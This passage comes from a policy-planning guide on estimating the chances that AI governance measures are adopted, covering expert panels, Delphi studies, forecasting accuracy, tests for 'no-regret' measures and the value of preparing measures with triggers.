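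First, each expert studies the question alone and privately gives the lowest plausible probability, the highest, and then a best guess, with reasons. Asking for the extremes first makes people think about how they could be wrong before they settle on a best guess. A facilitator then shows everyone the anonymous estimates, and the group discusses the reasons behind them. The experts don't have to agree. Afterwards each one privately makes a second estimate, and the facilitator combines these, usually by averaging them.

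In this invented example, five experts consider whether Congress will pass a law by 31 December 2028 that makes frontier developers report serious incidents to a federal agency.

| Expert | First best guess | Second best guess | Second range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | 2–10% |
| B | 10% | 8% | 3–20% |
| C | 10% | 12% | 5–25% |
| D | 20% | 20% | 10–35% |
| E | 60% | 25% | 10–50% |
| Average | 21% | 14% | 6–28% |

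The discussion shows that E had counted a presidential order as a law. Discussion is most useful for finding misunderstandings like this. Averaging the first answers would have combined answers to two different questions, and dropping E as an outlier would have excluded someone who still had reasons for a higher estimate than the rest when answering the right question.

The method of averaging expert estimates matters when probabilities are small. If one expert says 1% and another says 25%, the ordinary average is 13%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds (the square root of their product), which gives a probability of about 5.5%. Neither method is always right, and the planner should choose one before seeing the experts' answers.

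A Delphi study works similarly but normally uses written feedback instead of conversation. Experts in two such studies answered questions about the prospects of AI policy.

### RAND's American panel

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports an online Delphi study of 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy. RAND published the report on 25 March 2026, but the experts answered in January and February 2025. Over three rounds, they considered 11 categories of legal and policy measures that might encourage developers to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack, the misuse of AI to make a bioweapon, or loss of human control.

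The experts judged the desirability and feasibility of most categories to be uncertain. They rated incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards as the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least. By the last round, they had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. They also thought it unlikely that the federal government would adopt comprehensive measures against catastrophic AI risks in the next five to ten years.

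Romanosky and colleagues conclude that progress may depend on states, companies and non-governmental organisations. They suggest that decision-makers focus on the better-rated measures that don't need the federal government. Well-designed disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for dangerous flaws could fix some of these measures' weaknesses fairly soon.

Planners can't copy these ratings into the adoption column. A measure is feasible if a government could carry it out, but governments leave many feasible measures undone. A category's overall promise also combines feasibility with desirability. The experts might have rated mandatory audits poorly because they thought Congress would never pass them, because they thought audits would do little good, or both. Using overall promise as a probability of adoption could therefore count doubts about a measure's effect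 twice.

The ten-year forecast about comprehensive federal action is also useful for plans that cover the next three years, as most current plans do. If the chance of action is low over ten years, it can't be higher over the next three.

The fall in feasibility ratings between rounds is hard to interpret. The experts may have learned of lasting obstacles from one another, which would make their later ratings better informed. They may also have reacted when President Trump revoked earlier federal AI policy on 23 January 2025, during the study, in which case the later ratings partly reflect the political mood in Washington that winter.

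### What Europeans wanted and what they expected

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a Policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method that tries to bring out disagreements instead of producing a consensus. They invited 203 European specialists in mid-2024, and 29 took part in at least one of two rounds. Participants separately rated how probable and how desirable several statements about the future were, on scales from 1 to 5.

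What the experts wanted often differed from what they expected. About 86% thought it desirable or very desirable to have robust global institutions for governing AI by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought it likely or very likely. The experts also favored new ways for citizens to take part in AI governance, such as citizen panels, but rated them much less probable than desirable. No expert wanted AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, but 81% expected it to.

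Ojanen and colleagues call this a desirability–probability gap. They suggest that rapid progress and the idea of an AI race make the most desirable policies seem unrealistic. Another explanation is that governments tend to adopt the desirable measures that are easy, which removes them from the list of proposals. The desirable measures left on the list would then be difficult even if AI policy were no harder than other policy. The gap is still evidence of the experts' honesty, since people who believed what they hoped would have rated the popular measures as probable. The experts were also not pessimistic about everything, as only 19% thought it likely that EU regulation would drive companies and skilled workers abroad.

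The two panels disagreed about voluntary measures. The Americans rated voluntary standards among the most promising options, while 80% of the Europeans who answered rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation. Different political systems explain some of this disagreement. The European study also had few respondents from industry (two of 22 in the first round and one of 19 in the second), which may have contributed. The questions also differed, and the same person could believe that voluntary standards are the best achievable option in the US but a poor basis for EU policy.

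A "3" on the European scale may mean "about even", "it depends" or "no idea", so it can't be read as a 50% probability. More than a third of the experts chose it for the global institutions. The second round did not ask people to revise their first answers, and only 12 of its 19 respondents had taken part before, so the study can't show how opinions changed. It is more useful for identifying obstacles than for numerical estimates. Its respondents thought that the future of EU rules depended above all on money and staff for enforcement, which suggests that a planner could also ask whether the responsible body will fund the measure after adopting it.

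### How accurate forecasters are

The best human forecasters predict well on general questions, and AI systems have nearly caught up with them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion on another test.

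A planner can therefore get a competent second opinion on dozens of measures for very little money. Using more bots does not necessarily improve the forecast, so it is better to select a few with good records. In the Metaculus comparison, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

Where a prediction market exists, its price is hard to beat. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined ForecastBench questions for which forecasters received the current market price. None of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 reliably did better than that price once the analysis allowed for the number of comparisons. A planner whose estimate differs from an active market's price should have a specific reason, such as knowing that the market's question defines the law differently.

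Nobody seems to have published a scored record of forecasts about AI laws, and the best-known cases would make a poor test. The table gives Brier scores for a naive forecaster who always gives state bills a 12% chance of becoming law and federal bills a 2% chance. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the bill becomes law and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

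| Proposal | Result | Naive forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, 2024 | 12% | 0.014 |
| California SB 53 | Enacted, 2025 | 12% | 0.774 |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, 2025 | 12% | 0.774 |
| Illinois audit law | Enacted, 2026 | 12% | 0.774 |
| Senate moratorium on state laws | Failed, 2025 | 2% | 0.0004 |
| Second preemption attempt | Failed | 2% | 0.0004 |
| Average | | | 0.39 |

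A 12% forecast for each of the 1,208 state bills of 2025 would have scored about 0.105, much better than a coin toss. The base rates look worse than a coin toss on the six proposals, which are famous largely because they got further than the others. People who learn about AI policy from the news will remember mostly bills of this kind and overestimate the chances of a new one. A prediction market that opens only when a bill is already prominent may have a good record but be no guide to a proposal that has no sponsor yet.

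The RAND study can serve as a small test of expert judgement, because its panel answered almost two years ago. Congress has passed no comprehensive law on catastrophic AI risks, while California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Both results fit the study's findings. But mandatory audits were among the panel's least promising categories, and Illinois adopted them within 18 months. The Illinois audit mainly checks whether companies follow their own safety policies. The experts may have had something stricter in mind, and they can be right about the category as a whole even if a mild version passes easily.

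### Why policy is harder to forecast than most things

With so few precedents, a single event can change the odds that a measure will be adopted. *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* describes how political interest in AI safety has risen and fallen. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023. Its successor in Paris in early 2025 was called the "AI Action Summit", and the American vice president said there that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone, who wrote the paper, expects that an accident or a startling new capability could revive that interest.

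Forecasters can handle this by splitting the question. Suppose a serious AI incident has a 30% chance of happening before the deadline. The measure has a 40% chance of adoption if it does and 8% if it doesn't. The overall chance is:

0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.176

The separate figures are more useful than the 17.6%. If the measure is needed only after such an incident, the benefit calculation should use 40%. The separate figures also make the estimate easy to update as soon as an incident occurs.

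Governments can also act without passing a law. In the European study, nearly half the experts thought it unlikely or very unlikely that safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on larger AI models within a few years. Ojanen and colleagues later noted that no concrete restrictions had appeared. Yet Brennen wrote in July 2026 that the Trump administration, which opposes state rules for frontier models, had recently restricted or delayed the release of some of the most advanced ones on national security grounds. These actions may not count as "severe" restrictions, but a forecaster who looked only at bills would have missed them.

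Early signs of political change are also easy to misread. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of an AI policy think tank, counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control over AI. It says the number has grown from a handful in early 2023, doubling about every 5.5 months. Growth from four to 40 in some 40 months would mean doubling about once a year, so the faster rate can describe only part of the period. More importantly, discussing a danger takes much less commitment than voting for a law. The essay counts only about three members who would push for safety even if it hurt them politically.

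The same essay objects to treating political will as fixed, since advocates can change it. This is a problem for anyone who publishes an estimate. If a respected institute says a law has a 5% chance of passing, funders may move their money elsewhere and the law's supporters may give up. The forecast then comes true partly because it was published. RAND's advice to concentrate on measures that don't need the federal government could have this effect on federal measures, even if it is good advice for each person who follows it. A high estimate can also hurt a measure's chances, by making supporters complacent or alerting opponents.

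Forecasters can fix this by stating how much effort the estimate assumes. They might give a measure a 5% chance if its supporters do no more than now and 15% if they run a two-year campaign with a stated budget. Funders can then see what their money might buy, and the lower number no longer looks fixed. The essay's author runs an organisation that does this kind of advocacy, and discloses the interest, so the second figure would be better coming from someone with no stake in the campaign.

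### Reporting an estimate based on thin evidence

The law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) tells its clients that federal preemption is "unlikely in the near term". That is probably right, and it may be all a compliance officer needs. But one reader may take "unlikely" to mean 5% and another 35%, and without a date nobody can show that the statement was wrong.

The IPCC has dealt with this problem for decades. Its reports give likelihood words fixed meanings, so "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%. The IPCC judges confidence separately, on a five-step scale from very low to very high, based on how much good evidence there is and how far the lines of evidence and the experts agree. For example, everyone can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, while somebody might give 50% to the audit question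 with little confidence, mainly for lack of a better idea.

Planners can borrow the separation and keep the numbers. The second row uses the average of the invented panel.

| Event | Estimate | Confidence | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one US state enacts an AI law in 2027 | Over 99% | High | 46 states did so in 2025, and 29 in the first half of 2026 |
| Congress requires frontier developers to report incidents by the end of 2028 | 14% (6–28%) | Low to medium | Congress passes few AI laws, but an incident could change its priorities |
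| Another state requires annual frontier audits by the end of 2027 | 47% (26–72%) | Low | One precedent, an uncertain number of bills, and possible preemption |

Agreement among experts does not by itself justify high confidence in an estimate. Five experts who have read the same three articles may all put a measure's chance of adoption at 10%. The person running the exercise should ask each expert what they relied on, and should lower the confidence rating if they all relied on the same sources.

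It also helps to state what a probability range means, because a single event has no true frequency for the range to contain. The range can reasonably mean that another well-informed group, working independently, would probably arrive at a best guess inside it. The planner can test this by giving the question to a second group that hasn't seen the first group's answer.

Each low-confidence estimate should include the next piece of evidence that could change it and a date to review the estimate. For the audit question, that evidence would be the number of states with an audit bill by spring 2027. If the other assumptions stay the same, ten bills instead of five would raise the estimate from 47% to 68%, and only one would lower it to 13%.

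## Testing whether a measure is no-regret

With estimates of impact, adoption and cost, a planner can start sorting measures into classes. Advocates are tempted to overuse the label "no-regret" because it is the most attractive class, and they use it to mean at least three different things.

### Three meanings in use

The weakest meaning of "no-regret" is that the world will need the measure in every scenario, which is how the appliedAI Institute uses the term. A stricter meaning is that the measure is better than doing nothing in every scenario, after subtracting its cost. The third is that it is better than every alternative in every scenario. Such a measure has no regret in the technical sense, where regret is the difference between the result of the chosen measure and the result of the best available one in a given scenario.

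The table gives invented net benefits, after costs, for two measures in the institute's three scenarios.

| Measure | Plateau | Continued pace | Accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | +1 | +3 | +6 |
| Public computing build-out | −4 | +3 | +10 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both measures could pass the first test. A country might need more computing capacity even in a plateau, because its firms are still adopting existing systems, but still lose 4 units by building more than anyone wants to rent. Only incident reporting passes the second test, and neither measure passes the third. If the government can fund only one, it forgoes 4 units in the accelerated scenario by choosing reporting, or ends up 5 units worse off in a plateau by choosing the build-out. Which loss matters more depends on how probable each scenario is, or on how much the planner wants to avoid the largest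 regret.

The third test also depends on the budget. A government that can afford both measures has no reason to compare them, so it can introduce reporting and decide separately about the build-out. When money is short, hardly any measure passes, because it would have to beat every alternative in every scenario. The first test leaves out cost. The second is the most useful in practice.

A measure can pass the second test without passing the first. Suppose a government hires engineers to deal with AI systems that escape human control, and that danger never appears. The engineers might still be worth their salaries if they fix the government's ordinary computer systems.

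Even the second test does not guarantee that nobody will regret the measure, because each figure in the table is an average. The +1 for reporting in a plateau might combine a 0.8 chance of gaining 2.5 units with a 0.2 chance of losing 5, if the law discourages companies from investigating incidents:

0.8 × 2.5 − 0.2 × 5 = 1

In one plateau out of five, the government would wish it had never passed the law.

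### How one think tank cut forty options to twenty

*AI Preparedness*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), applies this kind of test to a long list of measures to find those that would strengthen Europe in all five of CFG's scenarios. In Plateau, progress slows and AI spreads widely. In Big AI, a few companies dominate. In Arms Race, the United States and China are rivals. In Diplomacy, an accident or strong evidence of danger leads governments to negotiate. In Takeoff, AI systems automate their own development.

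The researchers started with more than forty options, many of them from an earlier study of Europe and AGI that CFG wrote with RAND Europe and several universities. Seven members of CFG's team independently assessed every option. They rated its urgency, political tractability and implementation difficulty on scales from 1 to 3. They also judged how it would perform in each scenario, noting where it would be especially valuable and where it might backfire. Each evaluator also stated how confident they were in recommending the option and picked a personal top ten.

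CFG kept the twenty options that performed well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and top-ten votes. It required every option to be concrete enough to carry out and wanted the twenty to reinforce one another. CFG flagged an option as potentially controversial if at least three of the seven evaluators saw a serious downside in a particular scenario or thought its value depended heavily on which scenario occurred, but flagged options could still be selected. The scorecards show urgency, tractability and difficulty but not the flags, so readers can't tell from them which options divided the team. This omission matters because a measure that three of the seven evaluators expect to do real damage in an arms race is hardly no-regret.

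The first option on the list is a unified EU capital market. European companies received only 6% of the world's venture capital for AI start-ups in 2023, and EU pension funds put 0.018% of their assets into venture capital, compared with 1.9% for American funds. CFG considers a unified market critical in Big AI and Arms Race, and still valuable, though less urgent, in Plateau. But it gives the option its lowest rating for political tractability and its highest for difficulty, because member states would have to harmonise insolvency laws and financial supervision that they have long kept under national control. It gives the same two ratings to protecting tax revenue from automation and to reducing Europe's dependence on others for energy, materials and security. All three options may do well in every scenario if governments adopt them, but a planner has to multiply that benefit by the small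 chance of adoption.

CFG does not subtract costs from benefits, so its robust options meet the first meaning of no-regret more clearly than the second. It expects reducing dependencies to keep prices and inflation higher in Europe than in the United States or China, and wants leaders to tell voters this. If trade stayed open and AI progress stalled, European households could pay the higher prices for years and get little in return.

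The options also depend on one another. CFG tells governments not to pick among the twenty, since its proposed "CERN for AI", an international research institution with very large computers, would need computing capacity that another option is meant to provide. CFG concedes in its annex that the scoring did not capture such connections. Suppose the institution costs 10 units and returns 15 if the capacity is ready, but only 5 if it isn't. It gains 5 units as part of the package and loses 5 on its own. Since several of the twenty options are unlikely to pass soon, a planner should test each one with and without the others it relies on.

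CFG's ratings are also less exact than the scorecards suggest. In the executive summary and the scorecards, CFG rates six options as very urgent, including hiring AI experts and researching how to protect models from misuse. The conclusion also lists six, but it replaces those two with simpler digital regulation and a stronger position in semiconductors, both of which CFG rates one step lower in the scorecards. CFG calls the scores "indicative rather than precise". A second group of evaluators from outside the organisation would have shown how much the scores depend on who gives them.

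CFG's proposed "Special Compute Zones" show how to repair a measure that fails the test. The public build-out in the table loses 4 units in a plateau because the government pays for computers nobody needs. Under CFG's proposal, governments would instead approve sites in advance, such as old coal plants with strong grid connections, so that companies could avoid permit procedures that can take more than 48 months. Companies would pay for the data centres and build them only if they expected customers. In a plateau, the government would lose little more than the cost of preparing the sites. But it would probably also gain less than 10 units in the accelerated scenario, because private owners could sell the capacity to whoever paid most.

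### What the published lists have in common

In the March 2025 newsletter *Import AI 405*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, called four kinds of action "no regret": supporting outside organisations that measure and evaluate AI, monitoring its effects on the economy, investing in chip factories and electricity, and improving security at the leading AI companies (Clark, 2025). Clark expected all four to help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. Because powerful AI arrives in all three cases, the test leaves out a long plateau, in which some of the chip factories might lose money.

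Clark also listed actions that people might regret if powerful AI took longer to arrive: extreme security at AI companies, mandatory third-party testing before a model's release, and loud public warnings about particular misuses. Security appears on both lists. Clark favoured more investment in it but thought that rules strict enough to make daily work unpleasant would slow progress and cause a backlash. A measure called "secure the AI companies" therefore can't be classified until somebody specifies how much security it involves.

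The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes no-regrets actions as steps that improve preparedness, situational awareness and institutional capacity "without requiring confident predictions about ...". This definition does not mention cost, so a measure can satisfy it and still waste money. In describing its six policy options, the report calls only one no-regrets, planning and wargaming for AI emergencies. A background paper in the same volume warns that some measures may be essential if AGI is imminent but counterproductive if AI develops gradually.

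In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues proposed a longer list of 23 measures in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. They want the government to prepare for AI that carries out AI research with little human help. They call their measures "low-regret", a more modest and probably more accurate term than "no-regret". One of their five criteria is that a measure should have low costs or clear benefits even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely. This is closer to the IPCC's 1995 definition than the other lists are, because it considers a measure's value if the problem never appears.

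| Subject | Clark | Federation of American Scientists | IFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing AI | Outside evaluators | Government testing capacity | More money for the government's AI standards centre |
| Information | Monitoring of the economy | Trusted channels with AI companies | Transparency laws |
| Security of AI models | Investment in company security | No separate option | Guidelines against theft |
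| Chips and electricity | More of both | No separate option | Export controls, more electricity and data centres |
| Planning | Not listed | Wargames and contingency plans | Guidelines for managing rapid progress |
| Other countries | Not listed | Coordination with allies | Talks with China, cooperation among AI institutes |

Several RAND publications offer advice. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six types of national strategy and ends with several no-regret steps that could serve as a foundation for any comprehensive U.S. strategy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends measures to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes. These include making the AI industry more resilient and finding ways to counter an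 adversary's AI-enabled weapons. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes an economic case for resilience, arguing that a country's gain from AI is what remains after subtracting the costs of accidents, misuse and wider disruption.

Testing AI and collecting information about it appear on all three lists in the table, while the RAND papers put more weight on resilience. It makes sense that information is useful across scenarios. A government can learn from it that drastic measures are unnecessary in a plateau, or that the time for them has come in an acceleration. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who write these lists read and support one another's work. The Future of Life Institute funded the Federation's report, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, welcomed IFP's list four days after its publication.

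Sources also disagree about which measures are low-regret. IFP, which makes 23 recommendations, includes tighter controls on exports of AI chips and chip-making equipment in its low-regret list. Marsh has doubts about both and calls near-term AI policy "confusing" except for two recommendations. A planner who finds a measure on one list should check whether someone else has found a scenario in which it does harm.

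### Five checks on the label

The planner should first check a measure's full cost, including the part that other people pay. *Radical Optionality* proposes measures that would put only negligible burdens on AI companies, with costs "measurable in taxpayer dollars", so taxpayers would bear the cost instead. In Clark's two lists, public money could pay for most of the four no-regret actions, while AI companies would bear much of the cost of extreme security and mandatory testing. A measure may be no-regret for a company and a poor bargain for the public, or the reverse, so the planner has to say whose costs are being counted.

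IFP prices one of its measures at $84 million a year or more: funding the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. Officials can then ask what they would get for that money if AI stopped improving. A measure meets IFP's criterion if it has either low costs or clear benefits, so a cheap measure can qualify even if it would achieve nothing should AI stop improving. One such measure would have little effect on a budget, but if all 23 of IFP's measures cost as much as CAISI, the total would be about $1.9 billion a year.

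Staff and attention can run out before money does, because many of the proposed measures need the same few experts. IFP gives CAISI a role in six recommendations besides the one about its own budget, from writing guidelines to running prize competitions. Hiring more people takes time, and CFG notes that recruits from industry may wait six to 18 months for a security clearance. Suppose a ministry has 20 qualified people and six measures that each need five. All six may be better than doing nothing, but the ministry can carry out only four, so it still has to compare them with one another.

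The next step is to check whether the measure could do harm in the worst scenario, and its supporters are seldom the best people to do this. CFG rates AI-powered cyber defence as valuable or better in all five scenarios, but warns that a badly configured or compromised defence system would become a target. Transparency can also do harm. Clark's August newsletter describes a game-theory paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia in which two companies develop a technology that may cause a disaster. When each learns slowly about the other's actions, a company may stop first and hope that a rational rival will follow. When news travels somewhat faster, a company loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so both may wait and neither stops. An agreement to stop becomes self-enforcing only when monitoring is faster still. The result holds at intermediate levels of trust in a simple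 model, and nobody has shown that real companies behave this way, but it is a reason to check whether a half-finished transparency scheme could be worse than none.

Reversibility limits the loss if the planner has misjudged a scenario. Hallegatte treated it as a separate strategy from no-regret, but it can bring a measure closer to no-regret. If the contracts for the public build-out let the government stop after losing 1 unit, its result in a plateau would be −1 instead of −4. Some effects are hard to reverse even when the law is easy to repeal. Clark worries that if experts warn loudly about a misuse that never happens, people will take less notice of the next warning, and a government could not undo that by withdrawing a report.

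Finally, the planner should ask whether the measure still works if the government adopts it late. CFG describes a study of AI and public values that the Dutch government commissioned from its scientific council. The council took three and a half years to produce a 500-page report, which came out three weeks before ChatGPT and did not mention large language models. Commissioning a study probably looked like a safe choice. Suppose the +6 for incident reporting in the earlier table's accelerated scenario consists of 8 units of benefit minus a cost of 2 that applies in every scenario. If the law takes effect after most of the serious incidents, the benefit might fall from 8 units to 1. The net result would be −1, so a measure that was no-regret in 2026 would no longer be so in 2028. RAND concludes more generally that governments must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it comes.

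### If it costs nothing, why has nobody done it?

The economists' objection to the IPCC's free energy savings also applies to no-regret AI measures, and the dispute behind it is decades old. A Harvard Business School project estimated in 1979 that the United States could use 30 or 40% less energy without reducing anyone's welfare (cited in Allcott and Greenstone 2012, *Is There an Energy Efficiency Gap?*). A later McKinsey study put the possible saving at 23% and its net value at $700 billion (cited in Allcott 2017, *Evaluating Energy Efficiency Policies*). It valued the savings at more than $1.2 trillion and the required investment at $520 billion, but left out the cost of running the programmes.

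Allcott and Greenstone reviewed evidence on home insulation, cars, appliances and rented housing. They found that the profitable investments people had failed to make were, on average, much smaller than engineers had calculated, partly because the calculations left out burdens that nobody had measured. For example, an engineer may count the price of insulation and the fuel it saves, but not the weekend a family spends emptying the loft.

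The review accepted that some of the savings could be real. ACEEE, which promotes energy efficiency, quotes the review's finding that "investment inefficiencies do appear in various settings". Rented housing is a well-known case. The landlord would pay for the insulation and the tenant would get the lower bills, so neither has a good reason to act.

Incident reporting for AI has a similar obstacle. A company that reports an accident suffers the embarrassment, while its competitors and the public get most of the benefit. Each company may therefore prefer that the others report first, and a law requiring all of them to report could leave almost everyone better off. Other measures are untried because they are new. For example, nobody could collect reports about AI agents until people were using them.

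The best reply to the objection is therefore to name the obstacle. CFG does this for one of its options when it explains that bureaucracy and salary limits have forced the EU's AI Office to hire mostly junior staff. The measure is then to change the rules on pay and recruitment, which has its own drawbacks. Officials on ordinary salaries may resent the change, and the public may distrust regulators who come from the companies they regulate. If a measure's supporters cannot say what has prevented it so far, they have probably missed a drawback.

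A measure that takes more resources than expected is most likely to fail the no-regret test in the scenario where its benefit is smallest. If incident reporting takes up 2 more units of staff time than expected in every scenario, its results fall from +1, +3 and +6 to −1, +1 and +4. It is no longer no-regret, but most governments would still want it. A measure that loses the label may still be worth keeping, depending on how probable each scenario is.

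### Are the lists too mild?

The other objection is that people who search for no-regret measures end up with weak ones. A small loss in a single scenario is enough to exclude a measure. Suppose mandatory testing of the most advanced models would lose 1 unit in a plateau, gain 3 at the continued pace and gain 30 in an acceleration. It would fail the test even if the chance of a plateau were only 5%. Incident reporting passes, although it never gains more than 6. Strong measures usually have large downsides for somebody, so the test tends to exclude them.

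Clark saw this problem in the 2025 list and said its four actions would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar admission in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He wrote that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on steps that preserved options, prepared for a fast reaction or gave the world more information. His examples are transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on AI's effects on jobs. "These are not enough," he continued, "but they have felt like all that was possible."

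Amodei now wants the government to regulate frontier models somewhat like aircraft. Developers would have to put them through technical tests and audits, and the authorities could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Fifteen months earlier, Clark had listed mandatory testing among the actions that people might regret. The evidence of danger has grown since then, and Amodei points in particular to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that exposed serious risks to cybersecurity. Testing is still not a no-regret measure, because it would be a burden if AI progress plateaued, but Amodei thinks the dangerous scenarios are now likely enough to justify it. Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it would have to comply with the rules but could afford to do so more easily than a small competitor.

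One reply is that the mild steps had to come first. Amodei argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real risks. Transparency could provide the evidence for a better law. Clark makes a related point in support of IFP's list, comparing AI development to a car with an accelerator but no brake and hardly any instruments. Measures like IFP's would add some of the missing parts. They would not themselves slow AI development, but without them there would be fewer options in an emergency.

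This is a good defence of mild measures as preparation for stronger ones, but it works only if somebody then adopts the stronger ones. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* explains that published data on automated research would let outside experts model trends, which would improve the government's response. That last step is doubtful, since Amodei worries that even the measures now under way are at least a year behind AI's progress. For each measure that provides information, a planner should be able to name a decision it could change and the official who would make that decision.

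A mild measure can also make a stronger one less likely, if legislators pass a reporting law and feel they have dealt with the subject. Suppose that in the accelerated scenario, passing the reporting law first lowers the chance of a testing law from 0.3 to 0.1. The expected loss is 0.2 × 30, or 6 units, which cancels the reporting law's entire value in that scenario. If passing it first raises the chance to 0.4, it adds 3 units. Anthropic's record fits the second possibility, since it supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois before it proposed binding tests. But Anthropic is only one company, and legislators may behave differently.

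A comparison with doing nothing can be too narrow, because doing nothing this year may leave room for a stronger law next year. One remedy is to publish the measures that narrowly failed next to the no-regret list, with the scenario in which each one failed and the size of the loss. Readers would then see that mandatory testing failed by 1 unit in the plateau scenario, and could decide whether that justifies leaving it out.

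## Conditional measures: preparation, triggers and revision

Mandatory testing did not qualify as a no-regret measure because it would be a burden if AI progress stalled. But a government can still prepare for a measure it expects to need in only some scenarios. It can do the cheap, slow work now, such as passing the laws that authorise the measure, hiring staff, and writing and practising plans, and leave the expensive part until a trigger occurs.

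### Dividing a measure in two

The table divides four measures that the appliedAI Institute considers necessary mainly in its accelerated scenario. The division is only an illustration and does not come from the institute.

| Measure | Done now | Done when the trigger occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for severe job losses | Write eligibility rules, test the payment system in one region | Pay income support, open training places |
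| Emergency fiscal measures | Draft a tax bill and estimate its revenue | Pass the bill and collect the tax |
| Rapid intervention | Give an agency legal powers and staff, hold exercises | Order companies to restrict a model |
| Separate "economic internet" | Agree standards, connect a few banks and hospitals | Connect everyone else |

The appliedAI Institute gives all four measures a 45% probability of need, but that figure applies only to the right-hand column. Officials have to do the work in the middle column before anyone knows which scenario will occur, so the government pays for it in every scenario. Some of that money will be wasted, for example on drafting a tax bill that nobody introduces, although a trained emergency team can help in other emergencies.

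The economic internet is hard to split into a small preparatory stage and a larger stage that waits for the trigger. Building a network takes years, so most of the spending has to come before the trigger, and a pilot with a few banks would not protect the rest of the country. A planner should judge it as an early investment and count nearly its full cost from the start.

For each capability they rated, Mengesha and colleagues asked whether a government could use it in time without specific preparation. They judged that it could not in the vast majority of cases. Existing institutions seemed better able to improvise against biological and cyber threats than against loss of control over AI or an AI-assisted seizure of power. Tools that act directly on private AI infrastructure, such as data centres, also seemed less available. No capability got more than two ratings, and the team treats the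 results as provisional. They suggest spending first where no existing agency could step in.

### What preparation is worth

Suppose the government needs a measure only in a scenario with a probability of 0.45. If it starts the measure now, it pays 6 units whatever happens and gains 10 if the scenario occurs. If it waits without preparing and the scenario occurs, it has to improvise and gains only 2 after costs. If it prepares, it spends 1 unit now and another 3 only if the scenario occurs, and still gains 10 in that case.

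| Course | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Run it from now on | 0.45 × 10 − 6 | −1.5 |
| Wait unprepared | 0.45 × 2 | 0.9 |
| Prepare, then deploy if needed | 0.45 × (10 − 3) − 1 | 2.15 |

Preparing wins easily, but the calculation assumes a perfect trigger. Suppose instead that the trigger catches only 60% of real cases. When it misses one, the government acts late and gains 2, as if it had never prepared. In 10% of the cases where nobody needs the measure, the trigger gives a false alarm and the government wastes 3 units on deployment. The value of preparing is then:

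0.45 × (0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 2) − 0.55 × 0.1 × 3 − 1 ≈ 1.09

Preparing is only about 0.19 units better than waiting. If the rate of false alarms stays the same, preparing is better only when the trigger detects more than about 52% of real cases. Preparations also need upkeep, because trained staff leave and plans go out of date. At 0.1 units a year, upkeep would cancel the advantage within two years.

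With this imperfect trigger, preparing beats waiting only if the probability of need is above about 0.39. The appliedAI Institute's figure of 0.45 is above that threshold, but the more careful figure of 0.275 for severe job losses, which allowed for fast progress without mass redundancies, is below it. At 0.275, preparing is worth about 0.16 and waiting 0.55, so a ministry in that position should look for a cheaper plan or a better trigger before it spends the money.

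A sensitive trigger also does better on these numbers. Each extra percentage point of real cases caught adds 0.0225 units, while each extra point in the false alarm rate subtracts 0.0165. If a lower threshold raised the share of real cases caught to 85% and the false alarm rate to 30%, the value of preparing would rise from 1.09 to 1.32. The calculation leaves out the damage that repeated false alarms do to public trust, which limits how low a government can set the threshold.

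An alarm from the original trigger would raise the probability that the government needs the measure from 45% to 83%, because the probability of a true alarm is 0.27 and that of a false one is 0.055. Deploying the measure would then be clearly right, even though one alarm in six is false. If no alarm came, the probability would fall only to 27%, which is a weak reason to dismiss the staff.

### The value of keeping options open

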